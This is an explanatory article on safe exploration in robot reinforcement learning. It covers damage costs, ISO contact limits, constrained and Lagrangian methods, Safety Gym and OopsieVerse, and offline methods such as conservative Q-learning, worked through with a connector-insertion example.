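# Safe exploration in robot reinforcement learning: conservative strategies and offline learning

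## Why trial and error is risky on a physical robot

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Engineers use it to give robots skills that are hard to program by hand, such as walking on uneven ground or fitting parts together. The method depends on exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. A physical robot that tries a bad action can strip a gearbox, break the object in its gripper or hit a person, whereas a program playing a video game would only lose a few points. Researchers who study safe exploration look for ways to reduce such harm, or rule some of it out, while the robot still learns.

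### States, actions and rewards

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. At each time step the robot is in a state, meaning everything relevant about its situation. It takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a reward function gives the step a numerical score. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1.

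In an invented example, a robot arm has to press a connector into a socket. Each trial lasts at most 10 seconds, and the policy chooses ten actions a second, each a small movement of the gripper. The state consists of the gripper's position, a camera image of the socket and the reading of a force sensor in the wrist. The reward is 1 when the connector clicks into place, which ends the trial, and 0 at every other step. Seating the connector takes about 12 newtons. The pins may bend above 20 newtons, so any force reading above that limit counts as a violation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a connector that seats after 2 seconds (20 actions) has a discounted return of about 0.82, and one that seats after 8 seconds has a return of about 0.45. The reward therefore favours speed and does not penalise pushing too hard.

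Many algorithms also learn a critic, or Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The algorithm can improve this estimate after every step, without waiting for the trial to end, by moving Q(s, a) towards a target that combines the reward r with the critic's own estimate for the next state s′:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

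This is the Bellman target. The maximum selects the next action a′ with the highest estimate. When actions are continuous, many algorithms use the current policy's action instead. Suppose the arm shifts the connector 1 mm towards the socket and receives no reward, and the best action from the new position has an estimated value of 0.80. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. If the old estimate was 0.50, the update raises it towards 0.792. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from the click to the movements that led to it. The critic also extrapolates values for movements the arm has never made.

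Some algorithms make these updates using only fresh trials of the current policy, which they then discard. Off-policy algorithms keep every trial in a growing buffer and reuse it many times. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings and no new trials. The choice matters a great deal on hardware because each trial can damage something. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned*, a review of their own work with grasping arms and walking robots, Ibarz and colleagues (2021) estimate that off-policy methods are about ten times as data-efficient as methods that need fresh trials.

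### Exploration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. It argued that to discover better actions, a learning system must sometimes try ones that look worse than the best it has found, and that it can predict the consequences of those actions least well. Common exploration rules do not account for this. Epsilon-greedy exploration picks an action at random with a fixed probability ε, and R-max treats unexplored actions as if they were good. The paper also warned that exploration with a consistent plan could do more harm than random actions. In the connector example, a steady push in the wrong direction builds up force, while random nudges partly cancel out.

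Trial and error on a physical robot can involve thousands of random actions. For *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues built a 1.2 kg four-legged robot, largely from 3D-printed parts, and ran two learning algorithms directly on it. The simpler algorithm made a decision every half second and chose at random with probability 0.255 (ε), so about 2,400 of the roughly 9,600 decisions in an 80-minute run were random. The other algorithm, soft actor-critic, begins with a phase of purely random movement. The team cut this phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly to protect the robot, and found that average performance was comparable.

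One remedy is to hand-code behavior that avoids known dangers. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter that switches to a fixed climbing routine whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. It is much harder for a search-and-rescue robot, because no one can list all the ways it might fail.

### What breaks, and what it costs

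Exploration noise makes a robot move jerkily, which wears out its motors and gearboxes. A legged robot that has not yet learned to balance also falls repeatedly, and Ibarz and colleagues found that these falls quickly damage the hardware. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills*, a 2020 study of small legged robots, reports that random exploration meant tightening screws and sometimes replacing motors. During the development of the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues saw worn foot tips, a fractured hip cover, and cracks in the leg housings and outer shell. In one learning run a leg broke, possibly because of a missing screw, and the team repaired it within 10 minutes and continued.

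The robot was built to withstand rough use, with oversized motors and joints that keep its legs from hitting each other. Its parts cost about 2,200 dollars, and both algorithms produced competent walking in about an hour. Random exploration is a reasonable engineering choice for such a machine, but this reasoning does not extend to a heavy industrial arm or to any robot that works next to people.

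Wear degrades a policy's performance well before any part breaks, because it changes the robot that the policy learned to control. Ibarz and colleagues found that worn gripper fingers caused a consistent 5% drop in one grasping policy's performance after as few as 800 grasps on a single robot. In extreme cases, a walking policy stopped working after a few weeks.

Tasks that require contact can cause other kinds of damage. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, warn that exploration can harm the robot, its surroundings or people nearby. Force is a main concern in their survey, because a spike at first touch or sustained pressure can ruin workpieces and tools or injure someone. Their typical tasks include inserting a peg into a hole, which is similar to inserting the connector. The arm cannot make this task safe by avoiding contact, because it has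 to push the connector into place.

Trial and error also loses time to resets. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Leave no Trace* that the bottleneck in many real tasks is that data collection stops while the robot waits for someone to reset the scene. In the connector example, a thousand trials of 10 seconds take under three hours, but if a person needs 20 seconds after each trial to pull the connector out and put it back, the total passes eight hours. If one trial in a hundred exceeds the force limit, the same thousand trials also produce ten violations on average, each of which may require a repair. Ibarz and colleagues describe two experiments, one with a hockey puck and one with a walking robot, in which people did the resets by hand. Both ended after fewer than 1,000 trials, when those people began to have back pain.

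### Why experience alone cannot guarantee zero failures

If the only way to find out that an action is dangerous is to take it and fail, no designer can promise both that the robot will never fail and that it will learn the task. For example, suppose a robot arm has to insert connectors into two kinds of socket that look and feel the same. The sturdy kind accepts the connector only after a firm sideways wiggle, which cracks the brittle kind. Until the arm first tries the wiggle, the data from the two sockets are identical, so the algorithm has no basis for treating them differently. It will either try the wiggle and crack a brittle socket, or never try it and never fill a sturdy one. Avoiding both outcomes requires information from outside the arm's own trials, such as the manufacturer's data sheet.

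Predicting that an untried action is dangerous requires an assumption about which situations are alike, and someone has to bring that assumption to the data. People avoid cliffs without first falling off one because they reason from similar cases, and a neural network can also generalise from one bad experience to others like it. If an engineer knows that contact force rises by at most 5 newtons for each tenth of a millimetre of travel, a reading of 10 newtons can show that the next tenth of a millimetre is safe before the arm tries it. Without that knowledge, the reading alone can't establish whether the next movement is safe.

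A cautious system can make failures rare even without a guarantee of safety. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to undo what the first one does, and blocked any action from which the second policy seemed unlikely to recover. In simulated tests, this greatly reduced the number of manual resets, but some were still needed because an imperfect recovery policy can fail to detect a dangerous state early in training.

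Methods that aim to keep the robot safe while it learns therefore bring in knowledge from other sources. Simulations or recordings can show what went wrong elsewhere. A mathematical model of the robot can predict where an action will lead, a trusted controller can take over as a backup policy when the learning policy gets into trouble, and a person can veto or stop a movement. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists most of these approaches and notes that human checks have a drawback, because the robot may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for a person to judge.

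The strength of a safety guarantee depends partly on how much engineers know beforehand. Puze Liu's talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* arranges methods by this knowledge. If engineers know both the safety limits and the dynamics (the equations that govern how the machine moves), they can aim for safety throughout training. If they know neither, the usual aim is a policy that is safe by the end of training, with some violations expected along the way. Any guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the knowledge behind it, so one based on a force model of a clean socket may not hold for a dirty one.

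### Training in simulation and the gap to reality

Training in simulation lets most failures happen where they do no damage. A simulator can run many copies at once, far faster than real time, and it resets itself. Ibarz and colleagues could train a four-legged robot to walk in simulation in two to three hours. Their early policies usually failed on the real robot, which they traced mainly to inaccurate modelling of the motors and signal delays. Once they had modelled both more accurately, agile gaits transferred without any data from the robot. Another common technique, domain randomisation, varies properties such as friction, mass or lighting during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions that may include the real ones.

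Practice on the real robot can still be necessary after training in simulation, because the gap between simulated and real performance depends heavily on the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an arm to shoot an air hockey puck into a goal. It succeeded in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table. Further training on the real table, 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, raised success to 71%. *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a large drop in the same game for a policy trained without domain randomisation, and attributes it to disturbances on the table that the simulator left out, imperfect controllers and delays. The gap is smaller in grasping. Ibarz and colleagues cite a policy that succeeded in 70% of real grasps with no real training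 data and 91% after 5,000 real grasps, a level that had previously taken more than 500,000.

Choosing among trained policies can also require trials on the robot. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation without domain randomisation and tested ten of them on the physical Open Ant robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the one that performed best in simulation ranked sixth on the robot.

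The same caution applies to safety methods. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports fewer falls during training, but all of those falls were in simulation, and it states that its method does not replace emergency stops or human supervision. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary. The hockey and grasping results fit that expectation, but the walking results show that some tasks can be learned with almost none.

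### The order of decisions

Suppose the engineer has decided to let the real arm do some practice with the connector. The engineer first decides what counts as damage and how much of it to accept. The limit could be no force readings above 20 newtons, or perhaps a few in a thousand trials, which a constrained Markov decision process expresses as a budget. Next, the engineer works out what the arm can learn before it moves, for instance from recordings of earlier insertions. The engineer then limits each movement, for example by setting a maximum speed near the socket, and chooses a backup policy that withdraws the gripper when a violation looks likely.

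After that, learning on the arm itself can start. The engineer has to decide how to update the policy learned from the recordings as new trials come in, and how quickly to allow forces and speeds that no one has yet shown to be safe. Someone has to watch, and someone or something has to pull the connector out after each trial. These precautions take time or reduce performance, so the engineer must also decide how many extra hours of training to accept to avoid one bent pin.

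## Defining damage and setting a limit on it

To keep the connector arm from breaking things, the engineer has to express damage as a number, called the cost, that the learning algorithm receives at every time step. The engineer then decides how much cost to accept and over what period. The form of this limit matters as well as its size, because two policies with the same average cost can ruin very different numbers of connectors.

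### From physical limits to a cost signal

The simplest cost for the connector task is 1 at every step where the wrist sensor reads more than 20 newtons and 0 otherwise, so the total over a trial is the number of steps in violation. Other measurements can define costs in the same way. Motor current gives an estimate of the torque on each joint, which the software can compare with the gearbox's rating. Joint encoders show how close a joint is to the end of its range. For a walking robot, a torso tilted by more than, say, 60 degrees can count as a fall.

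A yes-or-no cost is the same at 21 newtons as at 200. If the cost is max(F − 20, 0), where F is the measured force, it is 1 at 21 newtons and 180 at 200. Zhang and colleagues also describe limits on how quickly force rises, limits on impulse (force multiplied by time), and limits that change with the phase of the task. The engineer might allow 5 newtons while the gripper searches for the socket and 20 once the connector is aligned.

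These signals are stand-ins for damage, and they can miss it. A sideways push of 10 newtons may bend a pin that withstands 20 newtons straight down. A hard knock can also last only a few milliseconds, while the policy acts every tenth of a second. If the software reads the sensor only when the policy acts, it will miss most knocks, and the arm can learn to hammer the connector into place without those knocks counting as damage. The software should therefore record the peak force since the last action.

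### Where the limits come from

For equipment, engineers usually start with the manufacturer's rating. A connector's data sheet may state the maximum insertion force, and a robot's manual gives torque, speed and joint limits. The engineer then subtracts a margin for measurement error. For example, if the force sensor is accurate to 1 newton, a 20-newton rating becomes a 19-newton limit. If no rating exists, the engineer can press a few spare connectors until the pins bend and record the force.

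Where people work near the robot, safety standards provide the limits. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations. The new edition includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The contact limits are in Annex M, which is informative, meaning that it offers guidance rather than requirements. Robotiq, a gripper manufacturer, gives the annex's maximum for sustained force on hands and fingers as 140 newtons.

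IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains two distinctions behind such figures. The first is between clamping a hand, which then cannot escape, and pushing an arm, which can move away. The second is between force and pressure. The standard limits both, and the pressure limit matters most for sharp edges. If the connector arm presses bare pins with a combined tip area of 0.05 cm² against a finger at 20 newtons, the force is far below 140 newtons but the pressure is 400 N/cm². Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, calculate a pressure of 100 N/cm² for the weakest class of industrial robot and place that below the onset of pain.

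Robots in Class I, the weakest class, face lighter requirements. Their moving parts must weigh 10 kg or less, and the robot must be unable to exceed 250 mm/s or 50 newtons. Ferraro and colleagues stress that these limits apply to what the robot can physically do without its safety functions. Training a stronger arm to be gentle therefore doesn't move it into Class I.

The evidence behind the contact limits is weaker than their precision suggests. DGUV (2019), the German accident insurance body, reported that the values in ISO/TS 15066 mark the onset of pain and that most were provisional. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* traces most of them to unverified data from a literature survey. Robotiq says the limits in Annex M were carried over from ISO/TS 15066, so the same doubt applies to any value that ISO has not since revised.

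The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of the new edition of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards from 7 September 2026. A machine that follows them is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements they cover. The listing ends on 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. The standard covers workplaces closed to the public, including laboratories, but excludes household, medical and public-facing service robots, so a designer of a home robot must look elsewhere for limits.

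An engineer should not rely on a learned policy to enforce limits that protect people. Ferraro and colleagues report that one option in the new ISO 10218-1 requires the probability of a dangerous failure in a safety function to be below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. The learning methods below have not been shown to be anywhere near that reliable. They are better suited to limiting damage to parts and equipment, while a separate safety controller protects people.

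### Three kinds of limit

The most common formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost and a safety budget to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state it in its usual form:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over trials, and d is the budget. Discounting gives later damage less weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation after 8 seconds counts less than half as much as one at the start, although the pin bends just as far. The examples below therefore do not discount cost.

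A different limit caps the probability of any violation during a trial, however long it lasts:

P(c_t > 0 at any step of the trial) ≤ δ

The strictest limit applies at every step:

c_t = 0 for every t

Two invented policies for the connector arm show how much the choice matters. Policy A exceeds 20 newtons for a single step in half of its trials. Policy B exceeds it for 50 steps, or 5 seconds, in one trial out of 100. Both policies have an expected cost of 0.5 (0.5 × 1 for A and 0.01 × 50 for B).

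| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 0.5 per trial | 0.5: accepted | 0.5: accepted |
| Violation in at most 5% of trials | 50%: rejected | 1%: accepted |
| No violation at any step | rejected | rejected |

If a single reading above 20 newtons bends a pin, a thousand trials ruin about 500 connectors under policy A and 10 under policy B. The expected-cost limit does not reflect this difference because it constrains only the average. If the pins survive a brief touch but the motors overheat after a few seconds of hard pushing, policy B is worse, but it still meets the 5% cap, which ignores how long a violation lasts and how large it is. An impulse limit would account for both. At 25 newtons, policy A's violation amounts to 2.5 newton-seconds and policy B's to 125.

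The every-step limit avoids both problems but may be impossible to meet. If a few stiff connectors need 21 newtons, the arm can never seat them without exceeding the limit. The limit also doesn't cover harm that builds up below the threshold, such as gearbox wear. Because of sensor noise and unknown dynamics, methods usually guarantee this limit only with high probability, and confirming that failures are rare takes very many trials.

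A limit also needs a period over which it applies. Wendl and colleagues apply the budget to every policy used during training as well as to the final one. A budget of 0.5 violating steps per trial still allows an average of 500 over a thousand practice trials. An engineer with only three spare connectors needs a budget for the whole training run.

### A penalty in the reward or a constraint

The easiest way to make an algorithm account for cost is to subtract it from the reward, giving r − w·c, where the weight w sets how much damage counts. This works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but w is hard to choose.

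Suppose the arm can learn either a hasty policy, which seats the connector in 95% of trials with an expected cost of 2.5, or a gentle one, which succeeds in 80% with an expected cost of 0.2. Without discounting, a weight of 0.05 on cost gives the hasty policy a score of 0.95 − 0.125 = 0.825 and the gentle one 0.79, so training favours the hasty policy. At a weight of 0.1, the scores are 0.70 and 0.78, so it favours the gentle one. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.065. Above a weight of 4, the gentle policy's score also drops below zero, and the best choice is never to touch the socket.

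The engineer can't tell from the task in advance that 0.065 is the number that matters. It also depends on the scale of the reward. If a seated connector earns 10 points instead of 1, the switch moves to 0.65. A constraint is easier to state, because a budget of 0.5 violating steps rules out the hasty policy whatever the reward. Wendl and colleagues add that keeping reward and cost separate prevents an algorithm from using harmful behaviour to earn a high reward. However, the algorithm is more complicated, because it has to find a good policy and keep its cost within the budget at the same time.

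### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method, also called the primal-dual method, keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight automatically. It works with the expression

L = J_r − λ · (J_c − d)

where J_r is the policy's expected reward, J_c its expected cost and λ the penalty weight. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current weight and updating the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c − d))

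The step size η controls how fast the weight changes. With a budget of 0.5, a measured cost of 2.5 and a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.2. When the measured cost is below the budget, the weight falls, though never below zero.

Suppose λ starts at 0 and, for simplicity, the algorithm always finds the better of the two policies above. In the first round it picks the hasty policy, whose cost is 2.5, and λ rises to 0.2. The gentle policy is now better. Its cost of 0.2 is under the budget, so λ falls by 0.03 each round and reaches 0.05 after five rounds. This is below the switching point of 0.065, so the algorithm picks the hasty policy again, and the cost is again five times the budget. In the long run, the algorithm uses the hasty policy in about 13% of rounds, and the average cost is exactly 0.5. A real neural network changes more gradually, but its cost can swing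 above and below the budget in the same way.

The early violations follow from the update rule, which raises the weight only after the measured cost has exceeded the budget. The algorithm therefore has to cause damage before it learns to be careful. If it needs 20 trials to measure the hasty policy's cost, the arm accumulates about 50 violating steps before the weight changes, and the policy then needs more trials to respond. Starting with a large λ reduces this early damage, but the arm may then learn to avoid the socket. Wendl and colleagues note more generally that methods that scale to complex tasks typically fail to keep the robot safe while it learns. The Lagrangian method is therefore better suited to simulation, or to a machine that can withstand the early violations.

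### Constrained policy optimization and Safety Gym

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm designed to keep the policy close to the budget at every update. The algorithm uses recent trials to predict how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost stays within the budget. It also keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the predictions are reliable only for small changes. If the current policy is already over budget, the algorithm first changes it solely to reduce cost.

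The paper proved a limit on how far one update can overshoot:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

In this formula, δ is the largest allowed distance between the two policies, measured as an average KL divergence, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the overshoot can reach 14. A bound that large gives little assurance for a connector task with a budget of 0.5, although it describes the worst case and a typical overshoot can be much smaller. The proof also assumes an exact solution at each update, while the practical algorithm uses approximations and sampled estimates.

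Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019, tested such methods on 18 simulated tasks in which three kinds of robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The experiments set a limit of 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. Constrained policy optimization exceeded the limit on nearly all the tasks. Standard algorithms with a Lagrangian penalty stayed closer to it but earned much less reward. Even a policy that exactly met the limit would accumulate 250,000 units of cost over 10 million training steps, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

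Safety Gym remains in use, and Wendl and colleagues tested their 2026 method on it. In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) criticize a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, and several related benchmarks for recording abstract costs, such as coming too close to an obstacle, without modeling physical damage. A robot can get a perfect score even if it cracks a cup while moving it to the right place.

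### Simulating damage to objects

OopsieVerse, which Balaji and colleagues released in June 2026, adds a damage model to two existing simulators of household tasks. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100. At each step the software adds up two kinds of contact force on each rigid part. Force along the direction of the part's acceleration (F∥) represents knocks and drops, and the remaining force (F⊥) represents squeezing or steady pressing. The damage is then

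load = α · F∥ + β · F⊥

damage = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)

The settings α and β determine how sensitive the object is to each kind of force, and Λ determines how quickly it loses health above the threshold. A plate has α = 1, a threshold of 50 and Λ = 10, so a knock with a load of 52 removes 20 points of health. A wineglass has a threshold of 15 and Λ = 100, so a load of 16 destroys it. Heat and liquid damage follow the same pattern, but only one of the two simulators can model them.

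Users set these values by hand. The supplied settings give a beer bottle the same threshold as a wineglass and less than a third of a wine bottle's, which suggests they are rough guesses rather than measurements of real glass. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the model is an approximation, but it can still show a large gap between finishing a task and finishing it safely. GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, turned on a microwave in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in only 12%.

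The paper used the damage signal to train policies in three settings, each time subtracting damage from the reward with a fixed weight. An appendix shows how to rewrite the problem as a CMDP with a budget for lost health, but the experiments did not use it. A completed task counts as safe if every object keeps more than 95 points of health.

| Task | Training | Safe completion without the damage penalty | With it |
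|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cereal box on a shelf | Steering a policy that imitates people, 520,000 steps | 13% | 33% |
| Move a cup of water | Fine-tuning a policy that imitates people, 30,000 steps | 20% | 100% |
| Place a plate | Learning from scratch, 100,000 steps | almost 0% | over 80% |

The shelf task had the smallest gain. Its policy turns random noise into movements, and training changed only the choice of noise while the original network stayed fixed. Damage fell and the task completion reward held steady, but two thirds of attempts still failed or caused damage. If the test used 30 attempts, as the paper's imitation experiments did, safe completions rose from 4 to 10.

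The penalty's effect is clearer in the other two tasks. The water policy was trained to copy 50 human demonstrations, half of them unsafe. Before fine-tuning, it always moved the cup but usually caused damage. In the plate task, a robot trained on task reward alone learned to drop the plate, because that was the fastest way to bring it near the target. When the penalty was added, the robot set the plate down more gently.

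These percentages describe the policies after training. Any plates broken during the 100,000 practice steps were simulated, so the results support learning to avoid damage in a simulator but do not show that a real robot could learn this way without breaking things. Balaji and colleagues did test damage information on a real arm, but with policies trained purely by imitation. One policy learned from demonstrations collected without damage feedback, and the other from a set that excluded any episode in which an object's health fell below 95. Over 20 trials each on the shelf task and a water-pouring task, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 75% for the first policy and 15% for the second, and the rate of safe completion was 5% for the first and 65% for the second.

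## Learning from recorded data before the robot moves

Offline reinforcement learning uses recordings instead of new trials, so the connector arm bends no pins while it learns. The recordings might come from an operator steering the arm by hand, an older controller or earlier experiments. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The goal is to do better than the recorded policy, meaning the person or program that chose the recorded actions, for example by combining a quick approach from one trial with a gentle push from another. This requires the algorithm to evaluate behaviour that the recordings only partly cover.

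### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed recording

The Bellman target contains a maximum over all possible next actions, including those that appear in no recording. Suppose a robot arm earns 10 points for seating a connector, and the best recorded movement from a certain position is worth 6. The arm could also make nine unrecorded movements. Each is really worth 5, but the critic can only extrapolate their values, and its estimates range from 2 to 8. The maximum is therefore 8, so the target for the previous step becomes 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 when it should be 0.99 × 6 = 5.94. Later updates spread the error to earlier steps.

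A robot that is still practising would soon try the overrated movement, find that it is worth 5 and lower the estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that offline training lacks this correction. Algorithms with a separate policy have the same problem, because training the policy to choose actions with high estimated values pushes it towards actions the critic overrates.

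The effect can be severe even when the recordings are excellent. Kumar and colleagues list scores on D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated tasks, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. With expert recordings of a simulated running robot, soft actor-critic, an ordinary off-policy algorithm, scored −1.9, while behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions, scored 107.

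This is one form of distribution shift. During training, the shift affects only the actions, since every state in the updates comes from the recordings. Once the policy controls the robot, the shift affects the states as well. A single unusual movement can tilt the connector in a way that no operator ever produced, and the policy then has to act without data about that situation.

### Conservative Q-learning

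Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's values for actions that the policy chooses more often than the recordings do. It adds a term to the usual training loss:

loss = α · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which pulls each value towards its Bellman target. The first term pushes down the values of the policy's actions and pushes up the values of the recorded actions. The setting α controls the strength of this pessimism.

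The result is easy to derive if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each action. In a given state, let π be the probability that the policy picks an action and β the share of the recordings that contain it. The parts of the loss that involve this action's value Q are

α · π · Q − α · β · Q + ½ · β · (Q − target)²

At the minimum the slope is zero, so α(π − β) + β(Q − target) = 0. Dividing by β gives

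Q = target − α · (π/β − 1)

Suppose the arm can make a slow push or a harder one. The harder push has the higher target but appears in only a fifth of the recordings, and the current policy picks each push half the time. With α = 1, the values are:

| Push | Share of data (β) | Policy (π) | Target | π/β − 1 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | −0.375 | 6.375 |
| Harder | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

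The slow push now has the higher estimated value, so the policy shifts towards it, and the penalty on the harder push shrinks. If the policy changes in small steps and the targets stay fixed, it settles at 64% slow pushes, where both estimated values are 6.2. It still makes the harder push more often than the operator did, and its true average value is 6.36, compared with 6.2 for the recorded policy. With α = 0.1, the penalty is too small to reverse the preference, and the policy always chooses the harder push.

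The penalty depends on an action's share of the data, not on how many times it was recorded. Twenty harder pushes out of 100 get the same penalty as 20,000 out of 100,000, although the second estimate is far more reliable. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for their guarantee falls as the data grow, so an engineer with many recordings can use a smaller α.

That guarantee is a lower bound: if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. In the table, the estimate for the half-and-half policy is 5.94 and the true value is 6.5. The bound covers only the average over the policy's actions, so a single action can still be overestimated, as the slow push is at 6.375. The basic proof also assumes that every action appears in the data, because the formula divides by β. If an action was never recorded, nothing in the loss stops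 its estimated value from falling indefinitely. A neural network limits the fall because it ties the values of similar actions together, in ways that are hard to predict.

In the original experiments, CQL helped most with recordings of mixed quality. On a simulated walking robot with a mixture of random and expert data, it scored 91.1, compared with 2.7 for the best earlier method. However, pessimism can make value estimates too low. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this problem by computing targets over several recorded steps, which keeps the estimates closer to the recorded policy's actual returns. Very low estimates can also disrupt later practice on the robot, a problem that a variant called Cal-QL addresses.

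### Implicit Q-learning and behaviour constraints

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates the critic on an unrecorded action. It learns a second function, V(s), that estimates how good a state is when the robot takes one of the better recorded actions there, and it uses V(s′) in the target instead of the maximum. It fits V to the recorded values with a lopsided error called an expectile loss. At a setting of 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. For the two pushes, the average of the recorded values is 6.2, and this loss gives 6.69.

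The policy then copies the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight as e^(η(Q − V)), up to a maximum. With η = 1, each slow push gets a weight of 0.50 and each harder push 1.36, which raises the share of harder pushes from 20% to about 40%. IQL therefore changes how often the policy uses each recorded action, but it does not search for better actions outside the recordings.

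A behaviour constraint leaves the critic alone and holds the policy near the recorded actions. TD3+BC, a simple method of this kind, chooses the policy that maximises

Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

where a is the recorded action. Suppose the operator moved the gripper 1 mm, and the critic's estimate rises by 1 point for every further millimetre. The best compromise is 1.5 mm, because beyond that point the squared distance grows faster than the estimated value.

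The constraint becomes a weakness when the robot changes. If a worn motor delivers only half of each commanded movement, the arm has to command 2 mm to move 1 mm, but the constraint discourages the larger command. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) argue that a policy generally cannot learn such a correction from recordings of an undamaged robot if it lies further from the recorded actions than the constraint permits. In their simulated tests with disturbed joint commands, policies that continued to learn under such disturbances performed better than policies trained only offline.

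Another way to learn about actions outside the recordings is to ask an expert which of two actions is better, without carrying out either. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, restrict these questions to actions near the recorded ones and then weaken CQL's penalty where the policy's actions are familiar. Their results on simulated tasks are competitive. However, the critic of a stronger policy, trained by acting in the simulator, served as the expert, so the experiments do not show that a person could answer such questions reliably for a contact task.

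### Learned models with a penalty for uncertainty

A third approach uses the recordings to train a model that predicts the next state and the reward. The policy then practises inside the model, which can generate far more experience than the recordings contain. But the policy may learn movements that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, train several models on the same recordings and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar territory. MOPO subtracts the disagreement from the predicted reward:

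penalised reward = average predicted reward − η · standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose the models predict a reward of 8 for two movements. Their predictions of where the connector ends up differ by 0.1 mm (one standard deviation) for a familiar movement and by 2 mm for an untried one. Subtracting η = 2 points per millimetre of disagreement lowers the rewards to 7.8 and 4. MOReL is stricter and ends the imagined trial with a large penalty when disagreement exceeds a threshold, so the policy learns to stay where the models agree.

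The models can agree and still be wrong. If every recording shows a clean socket, they may all predict that the connector will slide smoothly into a dirty one. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues) also warns that uncertainty estimates from deep networks can be unreliable. Its method avoids these estimates and trains a conservative critic with the help of a learned model.

### How reliable these methods are

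Two large evaluations, both in simulation, found that no offline algorithm works well everywhere and that published rankings depend heavily on tuning. Tuning means choosing settings such as α or the learning rate, usually by training many policies and testing each one. Jackson and colleagues found that many papers report results after extensive tests in the target environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Methods that need hundreds of these tests are of little use on a robot arm, because any test may bend a pin.

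Jackson and colleagues therefore measured performance against the number of test episodes allowed. They compared ten existing methods on nine datasets. ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC, was the best method for at least one number of test episodes on five datasets, and IQL was on four. On tasks other than locomotion, the three model-based methods (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth and never beat behaviour cloning. Their designers had originally tested them only on locomotion. The way these methods train the policy may be part of the problem. When Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's learned model with ReBRAC, the combined method beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets.

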